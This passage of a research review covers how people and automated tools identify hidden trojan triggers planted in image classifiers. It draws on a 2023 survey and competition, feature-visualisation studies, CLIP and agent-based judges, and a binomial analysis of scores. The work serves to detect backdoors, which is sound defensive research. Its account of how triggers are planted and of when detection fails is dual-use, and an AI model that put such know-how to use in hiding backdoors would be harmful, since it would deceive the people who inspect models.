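| Smiley face | 26% | 82% | A yellow object with a face |
| Clownfish | 54% | 92% | A clownfish in water |
| Green star | 63% | 45% | A green, star-shaped object |
| Strawberry | 49% | 17% | A piece of fruit with a bite taken out |
| Jaguar | 22% | 13% | A dog in the grass with a toy |
| Elephant skin | 3% | 5% | A plate of food with bananas |
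| Jellybeans | 33% | 27% | A dog in a basket with a cake |
| Wood grain | 14% | 5% | Birds on a tree branch |
| Fork | 90% | 85% | A fork on a plate |
| Apple | 1% | 3% | Hands holding a blue and green object |
| Sandwich | 3% | 88% | A hamburger with lettuce and tomato |
| Doughnut | 6% | 76% | Three doughnuts in a bag |

The largest gains are on the sandwich and the doughnut. FEUD averaged 63% on natural features, compared with 25% for the older method. Reese and colleagues write that FEUD was designed mainly for patch triggers and struggled with the other types. That fits its results on styles but not on natural features, where its average was slightly higher than the 59% it averaged on patches. The comparison can't separate the effect of the diffusion model from that of the penalty for resembling the target class, since FEUD introduced both.

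The strawberry and the green star got harder to recognise. The caption for the star names it, yet only 45% of participants chose it, so they presumably saw the images without the captions. The strawberry's caption was no more specific than "fruit", and most people evidently took the redrawn images for something other than a strawberry. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's images the most realistic in the competition, but FEUD did not win, because the contest was about recognising the trigger.

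### Naming the four hidden triggers

Hieu Minh "Jord" Nguyen of Apart Research entered the second challenge using SNAFUE, which that challenge's rules allowed. The table lists every team's guesses, with the wrong ones in italics.

| Trigger | Target class | Success rate | RFLA-Gen2 | TextCAVs | Prototype Generation | FEUD | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
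| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | *Basket* | *Barrel* |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | *White dog* |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | Flowerpot | Potted plant | *Christmas tree* | Potted plant | *Boxing gloves* |

The teams using RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs named all four triggers, those using Prototype Generation and FEUD named three each, and Nguyen named one, for a total of 15 correct guesses out of 20. The organisers were fairly generous in accepting "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot". Both are ImageNet classes, so BigGAN had been trained to generate them.

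This result is much better than most of the survey scores, and the teams had no list of eight options to choose from. A random guess at which object makes a network classify an image as a coho salmon would almost never be "chair". But the people guessing were mostly the methods' developers, who know what their tools' output looks like when it goes wrong. They also knew that the triggers were objects in photographs, the type that survey participants had recognised most often.

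The rules also allowed teams to find the answer in other ways. A team that suspected spoons could run photographs of spoons through the network and count how many it labelled "lawn mower". It could also skip synthesis and look through ImageNet's validation photographs for those that the network wrongly labelled "coho salmon", some of which should contain chairs. Knowing the target class makes that search short. The 15 correct guesses therefore show what a determined expert can find with access to the network, which is more than anyone could learn from ten images alone.

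Both teams that named all four triggers used methods that compare the trojaned network with a clean one, and none of the other three methods does this. Five entries and four trojans are too few to show that the comparison made the difference, but it plausibly helped. The wrong guesses include a barrel for "drum" and boxing gloves for "punching bag". A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves are used with a punching bag, so a clean network may well make the same associations, in which case the comparison would remove them.

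SNAFUE had done well on natural features in the survey, where 77% of participants picked the right one from eight options. The list probably helped, because a participant who saw an unclear set of photographs could rule out most of the words, while Nguyen had to decide what the photographs had in common and which shared feature mattered.

A trojan's strength was again only weakly related to how easily people found it. The chair had the lowest success rate of the four and the spoon the second lowest, yet these were the two that most teams named.

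### Style triggers after the competition

FEUD averaged 12.5% on the four style triggers, the score expected from guessing, and according to Reese and colleagues most other entrants also did poorly on them. For the jaguar style, FEUD seems to have found the target class instead of the trigger. The trigger makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption describes a dog, even though FEUD penalises patches that look like the target class.

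Casper and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the failure on styles, and both may be true. Current techniques may be unable to show a style, or these particular styles may be too hard for members of the public to recognise even when a technique shows them. The competition couldn't separate the two explanations because it included no images known to show the style properly. Asking people to identify the jaguar style in photographs that the researchers had restyled would test the second explanation directly.

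They are more optimistic about the other eight trojans, noting that several methods have now helped people rediscover all the patch and natural-feature triggers. In 2023, people could already rediscover each of these triggers with the method that worked best for it, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would not know which method to use.

Members of the winning team later worked on style triggers, presenting *Style Trigger Visualization via GAN and Style Transfer Networks for Robust AI* at a conference of the Korean Data Mining Society in November 2024. Style transfer is a sensible method to try because Casper and colleagues used it to plant the style triggers.

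*DISTIL* (2025) criticises existing ways of reconstructing triggers for giving no assurance that the result is more than an adversarial pattern. Its method uses a diffusion model during the search itself, with the suspect classifier guiding the model as it generates candidate triggers. FEUD uses its diffusion model only after the search has finished, when the classifier can no longer correct the output.

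## Human studies that used other tasks

In the trojan survey and the competition, people had to identify a trojan's trigger. Participants in other studies judged whether a classifier was poisoned, predicted how part of a network would respond to a photograph, or described a synthesised image in their own words. Most of these studies used ordinary networks, so their results show how much people learn from such images when the network contains no trojan.

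### Judging whether a classifier is poisoned

In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter asked 15 people to sort 50 image classifiers into poisoned and clean. The classifiers came from an early TrojAI dataset, and the triggers were polygon-shaped patches. The participants had a background in computer science and knew some machine learning but were not familiar with backdoor attacks. Each participant first saw ten example classifiers with the correct answers.

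The participants worked in three groups of five. One group saw adversarial examples of a smoothed version of each classifier and judged 89% of the classifiers correctly. Another saw adversarial examples of the unaltered classifier and judged 68% correctly. The last group saw only saliency maps of clean pictures and judged 52% correctly, about what guessing would give if half of the classifiers were poisoned. This is unsurprising because the clean pictures contained no trigger.

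#### Why smoothing makes the images legible

Each adversarial example starts as an ordinary photograph $x$. The optimiser changes it to $x'$ so that the classifier no longer gives the correct label, while keeping the total change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$, below a limit $\epsilon$. A photograph with the trigger pasted in meets both conditions if $\epsilon$ is large enough, but so do a great many photographs with faint noise added, and the search does not specifically favour the trigger.

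Sun and colleagues therefore ran the search on a smoothed classifier,

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(D(x + \delta)) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the suspect classifier, $\delta$ is random noise on every pixel, and $D$ is a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise from pictures. $g$ outputs the label that $f$ gives most often over many noisy copies of $x$. A pattern that depends on the exact values of scattered pixels has little effect on $g$, because the noise disturbs it differently in every copy and the denoiser removes much of what remains. A solid block of colour survives both steps. The optimiser therefore has to produce something large and coherent to change the output of $g$, and in a poisoned classifier, using the trigger's colours is an efficient way to do this. The random shifts and rotations in feature visualisation work similarly.

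The denoiser is essential because $f$ was never trained to handle noisy images. When Sun and colleagues smoothed a classifier without a denoiser, the adversarial examples showed no obvious pattern.

They also allowed large changes, with $\epsilon$ set to 20 or 60. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 20 allows an average change of about 0.05 when the change is spread over a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the change is confined to a square of 30 by 30 pixels, the same limit allows every colour value there to change by nearly 0.4, which is enough to make a conspicuous patch.

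These images mostly show regions of dense colour, which tend to match the trigger in colour but generally not in shape. Sun and colleagues also tried a black-and-white trigger on a classifier that separates pandas from aeroplanes. No distinct patch of colour appeared, since pandas are black and white too, and the only hint was that the black regions tended to have straight edges. A viewer can therefore notice that something is wrong with a classifier without being able to identify the trigger.

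#### What the 89% measures

Participants only had to detect trojans by answering "poisoned" or "clean", not name them. Those who worked with adversarial examples also had a tool for testing a suspicious region on the classifier, so they did not rely on visual inspection alone. The saliency group had no such tool, which may explain some of its disadvantage. The fairer comparison is between the two groups that had the tool, where smoothing raised accuracy by 21 points. With five people in each group, a 21-point difference in average scores is a 105-point difference in total scores, more than any single participant could account for.

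The study had only 15 participants and used one simple kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues left out TrojAI's filter triggers, which resemble the style triggers in the later survey, because their method doesn't apply to filter triggers. In their other experiments, the classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs had at most ten classes, compared with a thousand in the survey's network.

### Predicting how a unit responds

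Controlled tests of feature visualisation have mostly used networks with no trojan. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) studied single channels of Inception V1, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it as little as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

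Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic pictures made by Olah and colleagues' method, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster with real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. Some participants said they found the synthetic pictures exhausting to interpret.

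Real photographs have an advantage in this task because the questions are also about real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of networks are mainly meant to cover natural inputs. This is reasonable for ordinary units but not for patch trojans, whose triggers hardly ever appear in ordinary photographs.

#### Covering part of a photograph

A photograph that activates a unit usually shows several things at once. Dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so photographs of dogs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. Supporters of feature visualisation have argued that an optimised picture isolates the cause of the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by showing participants two versions of the same photograph, each with a plain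 square covering a different part, and asking which version activates the unit more. A person who knows that a unit responds to eyes should choose the version in which the eyes are visible.

Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image. Two of the researchers also took the test under all five conditions as experts.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts |
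|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic pictures | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic and real together | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key region | 66% | 70% |

Zimmermann and colleagues give the score for synthetic pictures as 68% in their summary and 67% in their results. Scores were only seven or eight points higher with these pictures than with none, and real photographs helped just as much. Scores also varied widely between units. Most were near chance or slightly above it, but a few units were easy, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black.

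People who saw no reference images still beat the 50% expected from guessing, because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the version that leaves the main object visible is right 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the version in which the square covers the plainer region. A score of 67% therefore reflects much less knowledge of the unit than a comparison with 50% suggests.

The original task with two photographs has a similar flaw. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which contain little or no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They could find the answer by rejecting whichever photograph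 resembled the weakly activating images.

Allowing for these baselines reverses an earlier ranking of how easy the two models are to interpret. The transformer scored lower than the ResNet-50 (80% against 83%) but further above its own baseline. The 2023 trojan survey had no control group that saw uninformative images. Its chance level of 12.5% was calculated from the number of options, and nobody measured how people would answer the questions without help.

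#### Larger networks and more data

A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more units and can give each feature its own. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. At least 63 people passed the quality checks for each network, and they answered questions about 84 randomly chosen units.

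None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and neither larger size nor additional data made networks easier to interpret. Real photographs again helped people more than synthetic pictures did. The trojan surveys used a single ResNet-50, and the finding on size gives no reason to expect people to find triggers more easily in a larger network.

Synthetic pictures did become significantly more useful when they came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples instead of an ordinary one. This supports Sun and colleagues' explanation of why smoothing works, since both robust training and smoothing make a network less sensitive to faint patterns. For inspecting a suspect network, smoothing has the advantage that it doesn't change the weights, whereas retraining might alter the trojan.

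The scores also depended on how strongly one photograph activated the unit and how weakly the other did. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic pictures fell close to 50%. The synthetic pictures gave people some idea of what activates a unit most, but hardly any idea of how it behaves otherwise.

### Newer methods and free descriptions

These experiments tested the visualisation method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, but later methods produce clearer pictures. One of them, MACO, modifies the Fourier parameterisation, in which each wave in a picture has a strength and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the strengths at values typical of photographs and optimises only the phases, so the search can't build up an unnatural amount of fine detail. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, in a test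 with 174 online participants on the two-photograph task, people were significantly more likely to answer correctly with MACO's pictures than with those of the older method.

#### VITAL: matching the statistics of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises a picture until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximising activation. To visualise a class, it uses 50 training photographs of that class as references.

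Take one channel in one layer, with activations at $P$ positions. The method sorts the synthetic picture's activations from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(P)}$. It sorts the activations of each reference photograph in the same way and averages them rank by rank to get $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(P)}$. The loss for the channel is

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P} \big(a_{(k)} - r_{(k)}\big)^2,$$

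and the method combines this over the channels of several layers, with small penalties on roughness and on large pixel values.

Suppose a channel has 49 positions and responds to the tines of a fork, which typically activate three of those positions in a real photograph. A picture covered in tines would activate most of the 49. Ordinary feature visualisation rewards such a picture, but VITAL's loss penalises it, which discourages the repeated fragments that make many older visualisations hard to read. However, sorting discards where each activation occurred, so the parts of an object may end up in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues found unrealistic structure in some pictures, including those of a Persian cat and a husky.

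For inner neurons, VITAL also multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much that activation contributes to the neuron being visualised. A neuron that responds to beaks may be most active on photographs that also contain grass, and without the scores, matching all the activations would put grass in the visualisation.

#### What 58 volunteers saw in the pictures

Görgün and colleagues tested the pictures on 58 volunteers in three parts. In the first, volunteers read a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched it. In the second, they compared pictures generated for inner neurons with photographs that strongly activate the same neurons. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods in both parts, but neither part required volunteers to work out what a picture shows.

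In the third part, each volunteer described nine pictures in a word or a short phrase, without a class name or a list of options. The pictures came from VITAL, MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics of real images. Each volunteer saw only one method's picture of a class, so they couldn't copy the answer from a clearer one. A language model then measured how similar each description was in meaning to the true class name. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for each of the other two methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

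Of all these tests, free description is the most like looking for an unknown trigger. But the similarity score isn't an identification rate, because an inexact answer, such as "coffee" for the class "espresso", would presumably also score well.

The choice of reference photographs would also be a problem if VITAL were used to look for a trojan. Clean photographs of cicadas would steer the picture towards an insect whether or not the network had learned the fork trojan. If the inspector used the poisoned training data instead, many of the references would contain a fork, but the inspector could then find the forks by looking through the photographs.

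A test in the supplement to *VITAL* suggests that the reference images strongly affect how recognisable the synthetic pictures are. Görgün and colleagues mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the reference set. The ResNet-50 being inspected still gave almost every synthetic picture the intended label, but CLIP recognised the right class in only 47% of them, down from 67%.

#### Confidence and accuracy

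Colin and colleagues also collected free descriptions in a study of six vision transformers, with 377 participants. Participants saw a MACO picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps marking where it occurs in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, or described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

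Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their performance. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, but they were worst at locating those features and agreed least when describing them. The study can't show how much the synthetic pictures contributed, because participants always saw them alongside the photographs.

In a study with 16 student raters, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses real images that strongly activate each feature instead of synthetic ones, because earlier work had found synthetic images less effective and harder to interpret in vision transformers.

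### Comparison with the trojan surveys

Real photographs had an advantage in the trojan survey too, but only for some triggers. SNAFUE, which shows people real photographs, did much better on natural-feature triggers than on patches. The prediction experiments could not have revealed this weakness on patches because all their questions were about ordinary photographs.

The results on expertise are mixed. Casper expected experts to do better than the survey's participants, and the competition's entrants did name most of the hidden triggers. But Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and people familiar with such networks. In the occlusion task, the two experts beat the online participants by only one to six points, even though they had designed the experiment. This suggests that access to the network helped the entrants more than skill at interpreting visualisations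 did.

Colin and colleagues offer a possible reason why hardly anyone recognised the style triggers. Across their six networks, people located features much more accurately when the activations were concentrated in a small part of the picture (a rank correlation of 0.91). A style trigger gives the viewer no small area to look at. The evidence is thin because it comes from only six networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship among individual units and found no reliable one.

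Results with Fourier pictures contrast most sharply with those of the trojan survey. In a second study, described in the supplement to VITAL, 42 people did the two-photograph task for a ResNet-50. They were right 90% of the time with Fourier pictures of four class neurons. In the trojan survey, people who saw Fourier pictures of the target neuron did no better than guessing. However, choosing between two photographs is easier than choosing among the survey's eight similar options, and the studies also differed in other ways.

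A more important difference is what the pictures had to show. For a normal class neuron, a picture that vaguely resembles the class is enough to pick the right photograph. A few insect-like textures would help someone choose a cicada over a lorry, but they wouldn't reveal that the network also responds to forks. Görgün and colleagues used only standard pretrained networks, so their participants never had to look for a feature that didn't belong to the class. Sun and colleagues' participants did have to look for something out of place, but they didn't have to name it, so they succeeded with images that might show only a patch of the wrong colour.

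## Whether a model can replace the human judge

The trojan survey used a different hundred people for each set of images, so Casper and colleagues needed a thousand participants to compare ten sets. A developer comparing twenty settings of one method this way would need two thousand. *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* also gives the time and cost of human evaluations as its reason for avoiding them.

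The abilities a model needs depend on its purpose. A developer who wants to predict whether people will recognise a picture needs a model that succeeds and fails on the same pictures as people. Someone inspecting a suspect network needs only the right answer, so a model that could identify a fork where people see only noise would be better than a human judge.

### CLIP's answers to the survey questions

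Casper and colleagues put the survey's questions to CLIP, the network that embeds pictures and text in the same space. For each synthesised image, they compared its embedding $u$ with the embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_8$ of the eight options, and turned the similarities into confidences with a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(u, v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{\tau \cos(u, v_j)}}.$$

CLIP's text encoder embedded the options that were words, and its image encoder embedded those that were images. The constant $\tau$ magnifies small differences in cosine similarity. If $\tau$ is 100, the usual value for CLIP, an option with a similarity 0.03 higher than another's gets about 20 times the confidence.

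For seven of the methods, the score for a trojan was CLIP's confidence in the right option, averaged over the ten images. For the pictures of inner neurons, Casper and colleagues used only the one that CLIP classified most confidently, because each of the ten shows a different neuron. This prevents irrelevant pictures from lowering the score when only one is informative, but the most confidently classified picture may clearly show something unrelated to the trojan.

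CLIP's mean confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods and averaged 13%, almost exactly the chance level of 12.5%. Human scores for the same methods ranged from 12% to 47%. The table shows the average and highest score for each trigger across the nine methods.

| Trigger | People, average | People, highest | CLIP, average | CLIP, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | 39% | 97% | 5% | 15% |
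| Clownfish | 47% | 93% | 39% | 90% |
| Green star | 26% | 73% | 4% | 18% |
| Strawberry | 22% | 69% | 2% | 4% |
| Jaguar | 18% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Elephant skin | 14% | 43% | 8% | 22% |
| Jellybeans | 16% | 45% | 8% | 22% |
| Wood grain | 8% | 26% | 0% | 2% |
| Fork | 44% | 98% | 3% | 5% |
| Apple | 43% | 97% | 16% | 80% |
| Sandwich | 43% | 100% | 54% | 95% |
| Doughnut | 28% | 86% | 6% | 15% |

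The human percentage is the share of participants who chose the trigger, while CLIP's is its confidence in the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a fork, and CLIP gives "fork" 30% and each of the other seven options 10%. Its best guess is right, but it scores only 30%. With eight options, CLIP's best guess must be right if its confidence in the trigger is above 50%, and must be wrong if that confidence is below 12.5%. So its best guess was right for at least 10 and at most 30 of the 108 combinations of method and trojan. More than half of the participants chose the trigger in 24 of the 108.

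The averaging also put CLIP at a disadvantage. People saw all ten images together and could rely on the clearest one. If CLIP's confidence in "fork" were 90% for one image and 5% for each of the other nine, its score would be only 13.5%.

This can hardly explain the result for the fork, where CLIP's confidence never exceeded 5%. 98% of people recognised a fork in the RFLA-Perturb patches, which CLIP also processed, so several of the ten patches presumably showed one. A developer who relied on CLIP would have had no sign that these patches worked so well.

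For the sandwich, by contrast, CLIP's confidence in the right answer was above 50% for five methods, but more than 29% of people chose it for only three. So for at least two methods, CLIP rated the right answer most likely when most people did not choose it. Its confidence was above chance for all nine methods, including TABOR, whose images are essentially noise. CLIP may have detected something that people missed, or it may score "sandwich" above the seven other foods for almost any strange image. Testing it on images of pure noise would help to decide between these explanations.

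Casper and colleagues concluded that people were more accurate and more consistent than the model they tested, and that human trials would remain the best standard until models improved. That model was released in 2021, and multimodal models, which take images and text as input, have improved a great deal since then.

### Captions for a set of photographs

CLIP chose from a list of options, which someone looking for an unknown trigger would not have. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate free description, using sets of ten photographs that SNAFUE had found for a network without trojans. BLIP, an image-captioning model, described each photograph. ChatGPT 3.5 then used the ten captions to summarise what all or most of the images had in common.

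ChatGPT's summaries worked when the common feature was a kind of object. It identified the cats that made the network classify envelopes as cartons and the children that made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles. The summaries were less useful when colour mattered. For black and white birds that the network associated with killer whales, ChatGPT mentioned only birds. For red and orange cars that produced the label "fiddler crab", it mentioned vehicles but not their colour.

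The photographs in a fifth set shared parallel lines, which the network associated with spatulas. ChatGPT reported no clear common theme. It received only BLIP's captions, which normally name the objects in a photograph and leave out patterns such as parallel lines. Casper and colleagues judged a person clearly better than this combination of models.

A model that takes all ten images at once would not lose the stripes in this way, but it could still describe the most noticeable object and overlook the feature that affects the network, as people did when they chose "bowl" for the fork trojan. The captioning step that Moore and Shriver used in FEUD has the same weakness.

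### Matching a reconstructed trigger to a real object

A program can name a trigger without describing an image if it has a collection of labelled objects to compare with the reconstruction. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* uses a collection of 50 accessories, such as sunglasses and hats, in various colours. These are similar but not identical to the planted triggers. For example, the network might have learned to react to one design of red sunglasses, while the collection contains another.

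The method first optimises a pattern that, when added to clean photographs, makes the network output the target identity. For each accessory, it then finds the position and size at which the accessory's pixels differ least from the pattern. It pastes each accessory onto faces at that position and size, and ranks the accessories by how often the network outputs the target identity. An answer counts as correct if an accessory of the right type and colour is among the top five.

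| Task | Pattern with smoothness penalty | Pattern without it | Brute-force search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, 50 accessories | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| One trigger, 101 other objects added | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two triggers needed together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The brute-force search skips the reconstruction and tries the objects at many positions and sizes. It still does far better than guessing, since five accessories picked at random from the 50 would include a particular one 10% of the time. The reconstruction adds 18 percentage points, and 30 when the collection is larger. The smoothness penalty that helped the program would probably have helped people too, because it makes the patterns easier for them to recognise.

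An object can activate the trojan without being the planted trigger. In the first task, 92% of the objects the method retrieved made the network misclassify more than 80% of faces. The researchers attribute the extra successes to triggers that the attacker introduced by accident. When they used the 80% threshold to detect trojans, the method also flagged half of the clean networks.

The method depends on guessing well what to put in the collection. The researchers knew that the triggers were accessories, which have natural positions on a face. Forks have no natural position in a photograph, so comparing pixels would work much less well for them. SNAFUE avoids this problem by comparing latents, but it returns photographs rather than a name.

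### Descriptions that a program can test

Newer systems generate a description and then check it against the network. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence with gaps, which the language model BERT fills. A diffusion model then generates a picture from the completed sentence. The classifier under inspection processes the picture, and the gradient of its output runs back through the whole chain to change the words that BERT chooses. A multimodal model captions 50 of the pictures produced by this search, and a second instance of the same model turns the captions into a report on what the classifier relies on.

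The optimised sentences helped most where the classifier relied on something other than the object itself. For 15 such ImageNet classes, pictures generated from the class name alone activated the class 43% of the time, compared with 63% for pictures generated from the optimised sentences. For 15 classes where the classifier relied on the object, the figures were 86% and 88%. This is promising for trojans, but Carnemolla and colleagues tested only ordinary biases. In the survey's network, the search might settle on the word "cicada" and never reach "fork".

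They also tested whether the reports described something real. In a textual version of a copy/paste attack, they added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the sentence that generated the pictures, and the target class's activation rose.

An agent can run many such tests in a row. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built on the multimodal model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA can generate and edit pictures, run them through the network and retrieve the highest-scoring photographs from a fixed dataset. To test a hypothesis, it generates pictures with and without the suspected attribute and compares the network's scores. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the hypothesis and tries again, up to ten times.

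Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 simulated models. Each combines an object detector with a second detector that lowers the score when a chosen attribute is missing. For example, a model might respond fully to a bench only if it is wooden. GPT-4 compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler systems and chose SAIA's as closer to the truth about 60% of the time when the model depended strongly on the attribute.

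Ten further models each depended on two attributes. Five required both together, such as one that required a bench to be wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five models, while a similar agent that did not test its conclusions did not find both in any of them. Requiring two attributes together resembles the problem of class-universal trojans, such as the green star on a wallet. In the other five models, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A trojaned class is like these models, since either a real cicada or a fork produces the label "cicada".

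SAIA also did worse on unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's priors limit which hypotheses it generates. This would be a serious handicap with trojans, because nothing about cicadas suggests testing forks. Retrieving the highest-scoring photographs might reveal the fork but not the smiley face, which ordinary datasets rarely contain. Synthesised images could suggest the missing hypothesis for the agent to test. Neither SAIA nor the people in the trojan survey had both synthesised images and a way to test hypotheses.

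### Checking the judge

When a model writes a description, someone has to decide whether it is right. *DEXTER* reports how people and a language model rated four bias reports. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average of 4.0 and the model 4.5, which Carnemolla and colleagues describe as strong agreement. But the two ranked the reports differently. The model gave its highest mark, 4.8, to a report that people rated 3.9, below two of the others. The human raters were also checking the reports against biases they already knew.

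*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) bases the check on prediction instead of general quality. A model describes a feature from up to five real samples that strongly activate it, then uses the description to predict which new samples will also activate the feature. Adding heatmaps of the relevant areas typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed samples and false alarms.

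If models both write and judge the descriptions, they may share the same mistakes. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this circularity in work on AI agents rather than images. It addresses the problem by using judges from three model families and confirming the main findings with people.

The trojan survey doesn't have this problem because the experimenters know the triggers and can mark multiple-choice answers automatically. It would also be easy to repeat with a current model. Casper and colleagues have published all the images, and twelve trojans with ten sets of images each make only 120 questions. Even so, there seems to be no published test of a newer model on the survey.

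The triggers have been public since 2023, so a newer model may have learned them from its training data, which was not a concern in CLIP's test. To rule this out, researchers would have to plant new trojans and recruit new human participants to compare the model with.

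## Why people score at or below chance

If the synthesised images carried no information, about one participant in eight would still choose the right trigger by chance. Many scores in the 2023 survey are close to that rate, but others are far below it, which guessing alone can't explain.

### Counting the scores against chance

Casper and colleagues gave 12.5% as the score expected from guessing, but they did not test each of the 108 scores for single methods against it. If 100 people each pick one of eight options at random, the number $X$ who pick the trigger follows a binomial distribution:

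$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{100-k}.$$

Guessing gives a mean of 12.5 right answers, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. The probability of five or fewer right answers is 1.1%, and the probability of 20 or more is 2.2%, so about 97% of guessed scores are between 6% and 19%. The table sorts the published scores by this range, which is a new calculation that Casper and colleagues did not report.

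| Trigger type | Above 19% | 6% to 19% | Below 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Styles | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Natural features | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| All | 48 | 34 | 26 |

If everyone had guessed on every question, about one of the 108 scores would have fallen below the range and two or three above it. With this many comparisons, it is also reasonable to apply the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% error rate by 108. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm at 5% or less, even though the same people answered twelve questions. The wider guessing range runs from 3% to 25%, with 43 scores above it, 51 within it and 14 below. Ten of those 14 are for style triggers.

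A score inside the chance range could come from guessing, or from a group in which a few people recognised the trigger and the rest were misled. A score well below the range means that people shared a tendency to avoid the right answer. Five of the scores are zero. If 100 people guessed at random, they would all miss the trigger only about once in 630,000 tries, so something in those images made the wrong options look better to nearly everyone.

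The methods fail in different ways. Target CPPN, the version of feature visualisation with smooth areas of colour, has seven scores above the guessing range, five below it and none within it. The two Fourier versions have 14 of their 24 scores within that range. People evidently agree on what a definite shape in a picture looks like, whether or not it is the trigger.

Researchers have tested few of the possible explanations. Casper and colleagues tested one on the trojaned network itself: that SNAFUE misses triggers because its photographs do not include them. Psychologists have tested how the list of options affects people's answers, but with other images. Most of the other explanations are inferences from how the methods work or from individual cases.

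### Images that do not show the trigger

Sometimes the images contain nothing to recognise. TABOR and the two Fourier versions account for 19 of the 34 scores in the guessing range, as one would expect if their images were close to noise.

#### Features of the target class

An image can also be clear but show the wrong thing. Filan used the dog classifier to argue that a search for images the network assigns to the target class may simply find ordinary examples of that class rather than the trojan's trigger. Casper liked the point and replied that most searches are not very exhaustive and may miss the most insidious faults, although better priors help.

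A better prior can also make the task harder. BigGAN has labels for every target class in the survey but none for natural-feature triggers such as the fork, so a search through it can produce the target class more easily than the trigger unless a penalty discourages the target class.

Even when a network has no trojan, a search for a trigger can easily produce ordinary features of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a publicly available, clean ImageNet classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, which are small songbirds, when a patch of 25 by 25 pixels was added. Enlarged, the patch resembles a junco's eye and beak. The survey's planted patches cover more than six times as many pixels, so a search for a trigger of that size has plenty of room for pieces of the target class.

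Liu and colleagues call such patterns natural triggers. In one TrojAI dataset, up to 40% of the 552 clean classifiers had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One clean classifier had to separate two blue octagonal traffic signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The scanner ABS, which optimises a small patch until the classifier mistakes pictures of one class for another, produced a pattern resembling the symbol and reported a trojan. The planted triggers in this dataset covered up to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues allowed ABS to make patches that large, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the clean classifiers.

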